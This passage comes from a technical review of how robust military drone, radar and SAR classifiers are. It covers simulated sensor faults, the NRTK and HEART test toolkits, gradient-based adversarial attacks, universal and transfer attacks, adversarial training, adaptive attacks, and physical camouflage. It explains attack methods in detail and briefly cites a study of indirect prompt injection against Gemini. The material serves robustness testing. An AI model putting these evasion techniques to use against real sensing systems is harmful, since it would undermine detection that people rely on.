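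Echoes off a wall can produce false drones, called multipath ghosts. A ghost usually moves when the real drone moves, so it can look like a second aircraft in a coordinated approach. Morales and Habibi simulate ghosts by adding up to four points to each frame at random distances and angles. These simulated ghosts jump from place to place, so a tracker that requires several consistent detections should reject most of them, but a ghost from a real wall can pass the same check.

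### Position and time data

A moving sensor must know its own position to locate anything else. It usually relies on satellite navigation, whose signals are so weak that a jammer can drown them out. When that happens, the navigation system has to calculate its position from measured accelerations and rotations, and small errors build up. A constant acceleration error $a$ causes a position error of $\frac{1}{2}at^2$ after time $t$. If $a$ is 0.001 m/s², the error is 1.8 m after one minute and about 180 m after ten. The resulting track is smooth and looks plausible, but it may show a drone inside a fence when the drone is still outside.

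A delay makes moving objects appear where they used to be, but leaves stationary ones in the right place. If the delay varies, reports can also arrive in the wrong order. A system that processes reports in order of arrival may then briefly show an approaching drone as flying away.

Misregistration means data from two sensors do not line up. Raghavan and colleagues estimated the offset between visible and infrared images in a sample of 300 pairs from their bird and drone recordings. It exceeded 5 pixels in 32% of them. Among the 264 pairs with matching annotations, 16% had an offset larger than the typical object in the pair. With an offset that large, software that combined pixels at the same position in both images could pair a drone in one with empty sky in the other.

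Testers sometimes imitate position errors by shifting the whole image. *REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) did this with aerial photographs, and the accuracy of its best scene classifier fell only from 97.4% to 95.2%. This suggests that the classifier can tolerate a shift of the scene within the frame, but it doesn't show that a system can tolerate an error in a drone's position, because the test included no map or second sensor with which a wrong position would conflict.

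### Physics-based perturbations and NRTK

Generic image corruption changes the pixel values of a finished image, for instance by making every pixel darker. Physics-based perturbation simulates how properties of the camera and the scene, such as the size of the lens opening, affect the image.

Darkening an image in software can give a very different result from simulating a camera that receives less light. checkmaite's *NRTK Tutorial* describes a generic brightness setting in which a factor of 0.5 halves the brightness. With a factor of 0.01, the software would divide both the signal and the noise by 100, so a pixel with a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 would keep that ratio, apart from rounding. If the camera received one hundredth of the light, the ratio would fall to 0.95. Brightening can largely restore the image darkened in software, but most of the information in the low-light image is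 gone.

The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) is free software for making such perturbations and testing image classifiers and detectors on them. The American company Kitware develops it, partly for a Pentagon programme that produces tools for testing AI. According to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, NRTK grew out of research with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. It reached version 1.0 in April (NRTK, 2026).

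The user supplies a labelled image and a description of the camera. For this description, NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* lists focal length, lens opening, pixel spacing and quantum efficiency, which is the share of photons that the sensor converts into electrons. The pyBSM software library then models how light reaches the sensor and how the sensor records it, producing a degraded version of the image. NRTK can repeat this over a range of parameter values, and the user runs the classifier on each set of images as a black-box test and compares the scores.

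Describing the camera also keeps the effects consistent. Halving the diameter of the lens opening lets in a quarter of the light and doubles the blur from diffraction, the spreading of light at the edge of the opening. A tester who sets blur and noise separately can easily choose a combination that no camera would produce. The strength of an effect can also be unrealistic. Raghavan and colleagues found that the weakest Gaussian noise in their generic test was about 17 times the noise they estimated in the clean visible-light images, and about 8 times their estimate for the clean infrared images.

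NRTK includes physics-based simulations as well as simple brightness changes and access to a general image-editing library. NRTK's *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision* lists no simulation for several of the faults it describes, including video compression errors, interrupted feeds, unstable frame rates and metadata that is out of sync with the images. These omissions matter for scenario classifiers, which depend on the order and timing of events.

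Kitware describes the perturbations as "validated", but NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026) reports that validation was incomplete as of February 2026. The developers had verified that the code implements its formulas correctly and gives the same result each time. There was much less evidence that the simulated images match what a real camera would record in fog or at dusk, because the developers were still collecting real degraded images for comparison and independent validation was also in progress. The default settings assume ordinary colour cameras, and the toolkit does not fully model the physics of infrared or SAR. The developers recommend it for finding weaknesses and comparing models, but not as the only evidence for deploying a model.

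### Measured robustness curves

Vinaykumar and Kamasani measured how low light affects three detectors with different designs. They used two collections of drone images: HERIDAL, which shows wilderness from high altitude and has 337 people in its test images, and SARD, which shows actors in staged rescue scenes from lower down and has 1,097. They reduced the light in three steps and added photon and read noise. They set each detector's confidence threshold on clean images and left it unchanged, as someone would have to in the field. The table gives recall, the percentage of people found. A "stop" is a halving of the light.

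| Dataset and detector | Clean | 1.60 stops (33% of light) | 2.94 stops (13%) | 4.47 stops (4.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERIDAL, Faster R-CNN | 74.5 | 45.1 | 11.0 | 0 |
| HERIDAL, RT-DETR | 79.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HERIDAL, YOLOv11 | 76.9 | 4.7 | 0 | 0 |
| SARD, Faster R-CNN | 87.9 | 41.9 | 7.7 | 0 |
| SARD, RT-DETR | 88.8 | 26.0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| SARD, YOLOv11 | 89.1 | 18.4 | 0.7 | 0 |

Faster R-CNN has the lowest recall on clean images in both collections and the highest in poor light, so choosing a detector by its recall on clean images would mean picking the wrong one for dusk. The strongest level of darkening corresponds to a dim dusk rather than complete darkness. An operator would have no warning of missed detections, because the detector's output is the same when it misses everyone in a frame as when the frame has nobody in it.

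It is unclear how much of the collapse comes from noise and how much from the darkness of the picture, which many cameras would correct automatically. In the same study, YOLOv11 found 2 of 759 people in 300 real night photographs. That agrees with the simulation, but the photographs show lit city streets instead of open country. Without daytime pictures of the same streets, we also can't tell how much of the failure is due to the night.

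Other faults did much less damage. On SARD, the strongest simulated rain lowered YOLOv11's recall only from 89% to 86%. Motion blur lowered it to 48% on SARD and almost to zero on HERIDAL. People are of similar size in pixels in the two datasets, but the blur kernel was 16 pixels long on SARD and 100 on HERIDAL. A severity level is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the object.

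*SDF-Net* (2026) reports a gentler curve for radar. The task is to recognise the same ship in photographs and SAR images. The paper simulates loss of focus by blurring the SAR images along the direction of flight, and compares a baseline with its own network, SDF-Net. Mean average precision here measures how high the correct ship ranks among the search results.

| Blur in pixels | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
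|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, mean average precision | 58.6 | 58.1 | 57.6 | 57.4 | 55.8 | 55.0 |
| SDF-Net, mean average precision | 60.9 | 59.7 | 58.4 | 57.0 | 55.9 | 55.6 |
| Baseline, first result correct (%) | 67.6 | 66.5 | 65.3 | 66.5 | 64.8 | 64.2 |
| SDF-Net, first result correct (%) | 69.9 | 67.6 | 67.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 66.5 |

SDF-Net's advantage of 2.3 points in mean average precision is gone at a blur of 7 pixels. According to the researchers, the blur removes the fine details that part of their network relies on, while the large edges of the hull survive. The share of searches with a correct first result sometimes rises with more blur, probably by chance. It changes in steps of about 0.6 points, which suggests only about 176 searches, so a difference of one point is about two searches.

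Li and colleagues tested 16 versions of classifiers that label a whole aerial scene, a task closer to scenario classification than detecting people or ships is. They applied 12 kinds of corruption at five severity levels. Motion blur was the most harmful on average. It reduced the accuracy of SatMAE++ from 91% to 29%, but reduced that of the older SatMAE only from 72% to 64%. All these experiments used still images, so none measured how blur or darkness changes a label such as "probe" that depends on a sequence.

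### Correlated, persistent and simultaneous faults

Most simulated noise is independent, which means that the error in one pixel or frame has no bearing on the error in the next. Independent errors tend to cancel when a classifier combines many values. If $n$ pixels each have an error with standard deviation $s$, and each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of their average is

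$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\rho}.$$

If the errors in 100 pixels are independent and each has standard deviation $s$, the error in their average has standard deviation $0.10s$. A correlation of 0.1 between every pair of errors raises this to $0.33s$, and averaging more pixels cannot bring it below about $0.32s$. Neighbouring pixels in real sensors share some of their errors, so SenseBench includes spatially correlated noise as a separate distortion.

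The pattern of dropout also matters over time. Suppose a system analyses one video frame per second for two minutes and loses 10% of them. With random dropout, it loses about 12 scattered frames, and the frames before and after each gap show roughly what happened in between. With contiguous dropout, it may lose 12 in a row, during which a drone at 20 metres per second can fly 240 metres and turn around unseen.

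A simple model covers both cases. In each frame, a working feed fails with probability $p$ and a failed one recovers with probability $q$. The long-run share of lost frames is $p/(p+q)$, and the average outage lasts $1/q$ frames. With $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.9$, the feed loses 10% of its frames, each independently of the others. With $p = 1/108$ and $q = 1/12$, it also loses 10%, but the average outage lasts 12 frames. Readers cannot tell these two feeds apart if a test report gives only the percentage of missing data.

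Scattered faults are sometimes worse than contiguous ones, though. Li and colleagues tested 16 classifiers on images with gaps and on images with salt-and-pepper noise. Ten did worse with the noise and six did worse with the gaps. The comparison is rough, since the two corruptions may not destroy the same amount of information. A plausible explanation is that a classifier can still recognise a whole scene when a strip is missing, while scattered noise affects every part of it. A gap could, however, hide a small drone completely.

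Real faults also occur together. Suppose a distant drone produces 100 electrons in a single pixel, the read noise is 10 electrons, and a detector needs a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 2. Without faults, the ratio is 7.1. If the light falls to a quarter, the ratio drops to 2.2. If blur instead spreads the full light over four pixels, their combined ratio is 4.5, because four pixels now add read noise instead of one. The detector would pass both tests, but with both faults together the ratio is 1.2 and the detector fails.

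Vinaykumar and Kamasani applied their faults one at a time, but note that a real flood at night would combine several. Software can apply one perturbation after another, but according to NRTK, this may not reproduce effects that happen simultaneously. The order also matters because a camera's lens blurs the light before the electronics add noise. If a tester adds the noise first and then blurs the image by averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours, independent noise shrinks to a third and the test becomes too easy.

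Tests on clean data can understate the value of a second sensor. In *Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion using a Transformer Encoder* (2025), microphones alone detected drones with 99.9% accuracy in recordings without added noise, so the radar seemed almost unnecessary. With noise added to bring the signal-to-noise ratio to 6 decibels (about four to one), including the radar raised detection accuracy by 16.3%. A test that degrades only one sensor cannot show how much of this benefit would remain if a storm affected both.

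### Training on degraded data

The usual remedy is to include degraded examples in the training data. Vinaykumar and Kamasani further trained each of their SARD detectors on clean images and images with the two milder levels of low light, but not the strongest. Recall at the strongest level rose from zero to 12% for Faster R-CNN, 6% for RT-DETR and 19% for YOLOv11. Some of the original failure was therefore due to the training data, but even YOLOv11 still missed about four in five people.

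The effect of low-light training on other faults varied by detector. Across 24 test conditions, such as rain, smoke and glare, Faster R-CNN's recall rose by an average of 3.7 points, although part of this gain may come from the additional training. Average recall fell by 1.9 points for YOLOv11 and 4.3 points for RT-DETR. RT-DETR lost more than 3 points in 17 of the 24 conditions, and it also lost 3 points on clean images. Training for low light can therefore make a detector worse in smoke, which a test limited to low light would not reveal.

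The improvement hardly carried over to real darkness. After the additional training, YOLOv11 found 4 of the 759 people in the real night photographs, up from 2. The difference between open country and city streets may explain part of this, but the result gives no reason to assume that a classifier that improves on simulated darkness also improves at night.

The results for radar are more encouraging. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) notes that the ground in simulated SAR images has weaker speckle than in measured ones, so a network can learn details of the ground that are absent from real images. Inkawhich's group added Gaussian noise to its simulated training images, and accuracy on measured images improved even though the noise did not exactly copy real speckle. One likely reason is that SAR researchers often take the logarithm of the brightness, which turns speckle from a multiplying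 factor into an added term, much like added noise. SARMAE uses a broader mixture for the same purpose, combining extra gamma speckle with Rayleigh, Gaussian and uniform noise.

Training cannot recover information that the sensor did not record. At the mildest level of low light on HERIDAL, the images clearly still contained enough information to detect some of the people, since Faster R-CNN found 45% of them while RT-DETR found none. At the strongest level, part of the loss may be unrecoverable for any detector that uses visible light, and Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggest thermal cameras instead. They also recommend measuring the light on board, so that operators know when not to rely on the detector.

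Estimating the degradation from the data itself is harder. Morales and Habibi trained a network to recognise which of 11 noise levels they had applied. It was right for 62% of the camera images but only 21% of the radar recordings. Guessing would be right about 9% of the time.

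## Perturbations computed from the model

An attacker with a copy of a classifier can compute which small change to an input will most increase the classifier's error. Testers compute such changes themselves to estimate worst-case performance. Fog and faulty pixels, by contrast, affect images in the same way whichever classifier receives them.

### From the gradient to an attack

A classifier's loss measures how wrong its answer is. A common choice is $L = -\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the classifier's confidence in the correct label $y$. The loss is 0.1 at a confidence of 0.9 and 2.3 at a confidence of 0.1. During training, software computes how the loss changes with each parameter and adjusts the parameters to lower it. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes how the loss changes with each input value, such as the brightness of each pixel. These rates of change form the gradient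 $\nabla_x L$. Brightening a pixel raises the loss where the gradient is positive, and darkening it raises the loss where the gradient is negative.

The threat model limits the size of the change. With $\delta_i$ for the change to input $i$ and $\epsilon$ for the limit, the problem is

$$\max_{\delta}\ L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } i.$$

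The usual limit for images is 8/255, which allows each pixel to change by up to 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. In *ARMOR*, a study of radar target recognition, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) justify this limit as small enough that people won't notice the changes and large enough for a reliable test.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, solved the problem approximately in one step. For small changes, the loss rises by about $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient at input $i$. This sum is largest when every input changes by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient:

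$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

The fast gradient sign method raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier from 1.6% to 99%. The classifier distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and the method could change each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits.

In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so a single large step may miss the most harmful direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

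$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big[x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ returns any pixel that has moved beyond the limit to the nearest permitted value. A tester runs this loop on every test image, starting from the image itself or from a random point within the limit, and checks the label at the end. The share of images that the classifier still labels correctly is its measured robust accuracy. This figure is an upper bound on the true value, because the search can miss harmful changes.

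### Random noise and chosen changes

A linear example explains why a small change can do so much. Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying 10,000 inputs by weights and adding up the results. Every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and each input may change by 0.02. If the attacker matches the sign of every change to the sign of its weight, each input contributes $0.01 \times 0.02 = 0.0002$, and the score shifts by

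$$10{,}000 \times 0.0002 = 2.0.$$

If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel. The average shift is zero, and its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.0002 = 0.02.$$

Suppose the classifier labels an image "tank" because its score is 1.0 above the threshold. An attacker can flip the label using half of the permitted change to each input. If the signs are random, even the full permitted change would flip the label only with a shift of 50 standard deviations, which no tester will ever see. Random changes would have to be 100 times larger, or 2.0 per input, to typically shift the score by 2.0. If the inputs are pixels with values between 0 and 1, that is twice their whole range.

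The difference between the chosen shift and a typical random shift grows with the number of inputs. With $n$ inputs and equally large weights, the chosen shift is proportional to $n$ and the random one to $\sqrt{n}$. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply to them.

Passing a noise test is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier will do in an adversarial test, even if the changes are equally large and the tester draws a million noise samples. Training on noise also does little to protect a classifier from adversarial changes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on digits with random noise of the same maximum size as their attack. The networks still mislabelled 86% and 90% of the adversarial images, compared with 89% for a network trained without noise. Training on adversarial images reduced the error rate to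 18%.

### One pattern for every image

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker computes in advance from sample images and adds to every later image. The attacker usually needs a copy of the model to compute the pattern, but after that needs only a way to alter the camera's images and does not have to know what they show.

The Dutch research organisation TNO tested computed perturbations on military vehicles. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, used public recordings of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, a pickup truck and an SUV. Each vehicle drove in a circle at distances from 1,000 to 4,500 m. The cameras recorded visible light by day and infrared by day and night. For each of these three conditions, the researchers trained a YOLOv3 detector and then, assuming a white-box attacker,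 computed a pattern to make it miss everything.

They first looked for a limit at which the pattern was effective but hard to see, and chose 8/255. At that limit, the infrared detector found 4% of the vehicles. At 4/255, it still found 72%, about as many as without a pattern, and from 9/255 the pattern became more visible.

They then computed a pattern from recordings of only two vehicles, the BMP-2 and the SUV, and applied it to the other seven. In daytime infrared, the median fall in mean average precision was over 95%, and the average over the seven vehicles fell from 62 to 2 on a scale of 100. The detector had been trained on all nine vehicles. One of the seven adds little to the result, because the detector scored only 11 on it without an attack.

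The researchers also checked that the arrangement of the pattern mattered. A pattern computed from images at 1,500 m reduced mean average precision at the other distances by 89% on average. Random noise with the same limit reduced it by 0.85%, and the same pattern with its pixels shuffled reduced it by 16%.

Patterns computed for one condition worked much less well in the others. The table gives the average percentage fall in mean average precision.

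| Pattern computed for | Infrared, day | Infrared, night | Visible light, day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, day | 97 | 39 | 29 |
| Infrared, night | 42 | 87 | 18 |
| Visible light, day | 7 | 2 | 75 |

Each condition had its own detector, so differences in the table could come from the kind of image or from the model. YOLOv3 was already six years old, and van Lier and colleagues do not know how well such a pattern would work on better detectors or on those that analyse several frames together. Their pattern might also be easier to notice than it looks, because it adds fine detail that a camera's optics would normally blur, which can make compressed files larger.

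### Attacks without a copy of the model

An attacker without access to the model can train a substitute, compute a change on it and try the same change on the real target. If the change also fools the target, the attack is said to transfer. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, measured how much the attacker's knowledge matters. They used the sign method on a small network that classified everyday photographs into ten categories.

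| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73 |
| Everything, including the parameters | 8 |
| Training data and network design | 10 |
| Training data only | 16 |
| Network design only | 15 |
| Neither | 18 |

The defender gained only ten points from secrecy. This may understate the benefit for military systems, because the test photographs come from CIFAR-10, a uniform public collection, and a substitute trained on similar photographs can closely resemble the target. Goodfellow and colleagues found weaker transfer between their digit classifiers. The ordinary network mislabelled 89% of the adversarial images computed for it, but only 41% of those computed for a network with adversarial training.

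A query attack requires no substitute model, but the attacker must be able to submit many inputs and see the outputs. If the classifier returns a confidence, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to an input and measuring how the confidence changes. For an input with 10,000 values, changing one value at a time would take 10,000 queries for a single gradient. Practical methods therefore change many values at once, which gives a rougher estimate. Some attacks use only the label.

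Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues describe FAKEBOB, a query attack on speaker recognition that succeeded in 70% to 100% of trials when a loudspeaker played the altered speech. In such experiments, however, the microphone usually stands beside the loudspeaker in a quiet room. When the RAND researchers sent speech over a real radio link, static made automatic transcription fail even on unaltered recordings.

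An attacker can realistically make thousands of queries only if they have bought, stolen or captured a working copy of the system, or can reach it over a network. A pilot who flies a drone past a guarded building does not see the classifier's confidence after each attempt.

### Warped radar images

An attacker can also move parts of an image instead of changing its brightness. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *SRAW-Attack*, did this with the MSTAR radar images. They divided each image into a grid of three by three cells, with the vehicle in the middle cell, and put a control point at the centre of each cell. Moving the points stretches the image smoothly, like a rubber sheet. With $\xi$ for the movements of the points and $T(x,\xi)$ for the warped image, the problem is

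$$\max_{\xi}\ L\big(T(x,\xi),\,y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\xi_{\text{vehicle}}\| \le r_1,\quad \|\xi_{\text{background}}\| \le r_2.$$

The limit for the middle point, $r_1$, is tighter than the limit for the outer eight, $r_2$. The attack follows the same loop as PGD, but each step moves nine points instead of changing thousands of pixels.

The researchers tested eight networks that correctly labelled 96% to 99.7% of the clean test images. In white-box tests, warping changed the label of 79% of these correctly labelled images on average, compared with 73% for PGD. The warped images were also closer to the originals than the PGD images were on two of three similarity measures.

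Zhang, Qin and colleagues concluded that the networks depend too heavily on the background. They point to a heat map of the image regions that most influenced one network's answers, and it highlights the background more than the vehicle. Their conclusion agrees with earlier evidence of shortcut learning on MSTAR. The attack results alone are weaker evidence, because the warp is smooth, so moving the outer points can also deform the vehicle's edges. A clearer test would keep every pixel of the vehicle fixed and warp only the rest.

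Zhang, Qin and colleagues compute the warp on a finished image. They acknowledge that producing it in real radar echoes "remains challenging" and suggest deceptive jamming as a possible method.

### Can an enemy reach the pixels?

All of these image attacks alter data after the sensor has recorded it. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues object that an enemy can seldom edit a remote sensor's pixels directly. That would require breaking into the network between the sensor and the classifier, and someone with that access could also launch more destructive attacks. They therefore describe digital, white-box attacks as "a best-case scenario for Red", the attacker. They conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. In their own trials, digitally inserted patches made three detectors miss almost everything, while printed patches were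 much less reliable.

The researchers' comparison with cruder methods is less convincing, because they computed the adversarial attack against a speech-transcription program but tested it on a speaker-recognition program. The speaker-recognition program identified 82% of unaltered voice clips correctly, 70% after the attack, 56% with added static and 32% after a reduction in the sampling rate. Since 70% is not the attacker's best case, these results are only weak evidence that an enemy would do better with simple tricks.

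Van Lier and colleagues also consider a white-box attack unlikely, but they list several ways one could happen. An insider or a thief could obtain the model, or an enemy could recover it from captured hardware. The pattern could then enter the system through a software update, a supplier or a maintenance visit. An intruder might also prefer a subtle pattern to a destructive attack, because defenders would notice a blank screen.

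Digital attacks are useful in testing even if no enemy can carry them out, because they can set an upper bound on the damage an enemy could do. Let $B$ be the set of changes that the tester permits and $S$ the set that an enemy can make. If $S$ lies within $B$, the classifier's worst-case accuracy against the enemy is at least as high as its worst-case accuracy over $B$.

A good result doesn't guarantee robustness even within $B$, because PGD does not search all of it. $S$ also often lies partly outside $B$, since a patch or a reflector changes a few pixels by far more than 8/255. A bad result doesn't show that any enemy could exploit the weakness.

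Digital attacks are also useful for diagnosis, even if an enemy could not deliver them. They cost little to run, are repeatable, and can show that a classifier relies on irrelevant features, such as the ground around a vehicle. They can also distinguish between two classifiers with the same clean accuracy if one fails after much smaller changes than the other.

### HEART

The Pentagon sponsors HEART (Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox), a software library for tests of this kind. IBM Research develops HEART within JATIC, the programme that also supports NRTK. It extends ART, which also comes from IBM. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set out to make ART a "definitive standard" through a programme on defences against adversarial attacks (DARPA, 2021).

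HEART offers a selection of ART's methods for people who test military AI. It sorts attacks by whether they are physically realisable, what kind of change they make and whether they are white-box or black-box. Its guides cover PGD, patches, black-box attacks and AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks.

HEART's *DoD Tutorial* follows a fictional test engineer who tests an object detector for drones on five aerial photographs of streets. The tutorial treats the detector's own confident outputs as the correct answers, so the detector's mean average precision on the clean images is 1. The score therefore measures how much an attack changes the outputs, but not whether the original outputs were right.

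Under a PGD attack, the score falls to 0.085. As a defence, the engineer then compresses each image as a JPEG before the detector receives it, hoping to remove the small changes. The score rises to 0.274. This attack is weak because it takes only one step of size 0.01, although the limit is 0.03. It also uses gradients from the undefended detector, because the software cannot compute them through the compression.

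The engineer finally tries a patch, whose strong local pattern is more likely to survive compression. HEART's tutorial calls this an adaptive attack, meaning one that exploits knowledge of the defence. However, the tutorial computes the patch against the undefended detector, uses one image and includes only a visual check of the result. It therefore shows how to carry out the procedure but not how much protection the compression gives.

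### Adversarial training and its cost

In adversarial training, software runs PGD against the current model for each batch of training images and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. With $\theta$ for the parameters, the aim is

$$\min_\theta\ E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

With ten PGD steps, each round of training requires roughly eleven times as much computation. Wickramasinghe and colleagues add that robust models often have to be wider or deeper, which is a problem on a small satellite. They removed the less important parts of the models after training, which made them up to 18.3 times smaller while preserving robustness.

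Even with adversarial training, accuracy falls steeply as the attack gets stronger. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports the following accuracy percentages for two networks trained on a mix of clean images and images attacked at various strengths. The images again come from CIFAR-10.

| Largest change per pixel | None | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
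|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 92.1 | 86.4 | 80.4 | 66.7 | 43.5 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 94.2 | 89.0 | 82.6 | 69.4 | 48.3 |

Doubling the weight on clean images raised the larger network's clean accuracy by 0.4 points and lowered its accuracy at 8/255 by 1.6 points. Both accuracies rose slightly for the smaller network, so improving one does not always lower the other.

Accuracy on clean images and robustness to attack often conflict, though. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) relates this trade-off to the features that a model learns. Some features help with clean images, but small changes can reverse them. Suppose one strong feature has size 1 and points to the correct label 90% of the time. Another 10,000 weak features each average 0.01 in the correct direction, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.3. The average of the weak features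 has a standard deviation of 0.003, so a classifier that uses it is right more than 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change each feature by 0.02 can move this average from 0.01 to −0.01, and the classifier is then almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature stays 90% accurate under the same attack, but it is nearly ten points less accurate than the first classifier on clean data.

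Adversarial training does not always make a classifier less accurate on clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues found that it lowered the error rate on clean images of handwritten digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) describes a method that changes training images only outside the regions a person has marked as meaningful. This recovered some of the accuracy lost on clean images, and the models stayed largely robust.

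Whether adversarial training is worth the loss in clean accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose it raises accuracy under attack from 5% to 45% but lowers clean accuracy by 3 points. If all errors are equally harmful, it is worthwhile only if more than 3/43, or about 7%, of inputs are under attack. The real share may be far lower if RAND's objection is right. But an enemy would attack when errors do the most harm, so the break-even share could also be much lower than 7%.

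The protection may also not extend to other kinds of attack. Zhang, Qin and colleagues applied PGD-based adversarial training to one of their radar networks. PGD's success rate fell from 79% to 48%, but warping's fell only from 82% to 63%. JPEG compression reduced PGD's success rate to 46% but warping's only to 79%.

### Attacks designed against the defence

*AutoAdvExBench* (2025) divides most defences into three groups. Some train the classifier on adversarial examples, some detect and reject suspicious inputs, and others try to clean the input first, for example with JPEG compression. Researchers have repeatedly reported success with such defences, and others have then broken them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks defeated ten detection methods in one early study and thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020 in another. Of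 nine defences at a leading conference in 2018, seven relied on obfuscated gradients.

A defence obfuscates gradients when it makes them useless to the attacker without removing the harmful changes. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, so a tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the result. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, and PGD makes no progress. An attacker can get around this by computing the gradient from an approximation of the compression, then checking the result on the real system.

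A defence can also exploit an assumption in a standard test such as AutoAttack. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines defences that pair each real class with a dummy class, so a classifier with ten classes has twenty outputs. Training steers adversarial images of a tank, for example, towards "dummy tank", which the system converts back to "tank". AutoAttack tries only to raise some other output above "tank", and the easiest one to raise is "dummy tank", so the system still gives the correct label.

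Yu and colleagues designed an attack that lowers the scores for both "tank" and "dummy tank", so that a different real class wins. One defence that uses dummy classes was 58.61% accurate under AutoAttack at a limit of 8/255, but 29.52% accurate under the new attack. The classifier was the same in both tests, so about half of its apparent robustness came from the choice of attack.

Adaptive attacks do not always do better than fixed ones. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested defences against malicious instructions hidden in the text that a language model reads. The adaptive attack matched or beat the fixed one in 16 of 24 comparisons, and the fixed attack was more successful in the other eight. Language models differ greatly from radar classifiers, but it is sensible to run both kinds of attack on either and report the worse result.

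The attack code may contain errors. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) re-examined an adaptive attack that had apparently reduced a defence's accuracy to almost zero. The code had allowed changes of about 83/255 instead of the intended limit of 8/255. Within the correct limit, the defence kept a meaningful part of its robustness. A tester can catch this error by measuring the largest pixel difference between each altered image and its original before counting failures.

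## Camouflage, decoys and reflectors in the physical scene

Any army can repaint a truck, put up an inflatable tank or fix a metal reflector to a turret. These changes reach the classifier through its sensor, so the attacker doesn't need to break into the system. However, the attacker has less control over what the sensor records, and RAND's printed patches were much less reliable than its digital ones.

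### What a physical change has to survive

A camera captures less detail at greater distances. If a truck has painted stripes 20 cm wide and each pixel of a drone's camera covers 5 cm at 500 m, each stripe is four pixels wide. At 4 km, each pixel covers 40 cm and averages a dark stripe and a light one into grey, so the pattern disappears.

A flat panel on the side of a truck looks half as wide from 60 degrees off head-on, and it is out of sight from the other side. Light and weather also change the pattern's brightness and colour. Rain darkens many paints, and mud covers them. Digital attacks are usually limited to changing each pixel by 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, but a cloud passing in front of the sun can reduce the light on the panel severalfold.

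The sensor then processes what it receives. A camera adjusts exposure and compresses the picture. In a SAR image, a reflector that sways a few millimetres in the wind may appear as a smear instead of a sharp point.

People may also notice a visible change such as zebra stripes on a truck. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025), a simulation study of reflectors around military vehicles, argues that subtlety matters less in radar images, because people find them hard to interpret and probably rely on software. This argument holds only if nobody also checks the vehicle with a camera.

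DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a call for proposals to test attacks in the field, also notes that adversarial patches have to work despite changes in view angle, lighting, weather and glare. Like RAND, DARPA regards experiments with full access as a best case for the attacker and considers it an open question whether attacks in the field come close to those results.

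### Optimising over many views

A physical attack needs a change that works across the conditions in which the sensor might see it. Let $c$ be the physical change, $C$ the set of changes the attacker could make, and $v$ a viewing condition, such as a particular angle, distance and light. The function $O(S+c,\,v)$ gives the image of the altered scene under that condition. With $L$ for the loss and $y$ for the true label, the attacker looks for

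$$\max_{c \in C}\ E_{v}\big[L\big(f(O(S+c,\,v)),\,y\big)\big].$$

Researchers often call this approach expectation over transformation. Software makes a small adjustment to the physical change, averages the loss over a sample of views, and keeps the adjustment if the average rises. Where it can compute gradients, it can use them to choose the adjustment. The result is a worst case over physical changes, measured by average loss across views, because the attacker chooses the paint but not the drone's approach.

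Success from a single angle is weak evidence that a change works overall. Suppose change A always causes an error, but only within 10 degrees of one compass direction, while change B causes an error 40% of the time from every direction. A test from A's best angle would show error rates of 100% for A and 40% for B. But if the drone is equally likely to approach from any direction, A works only 20/360, or about 6%, of the time. A drone circling the truck would also leave the arc where A works within seconds.

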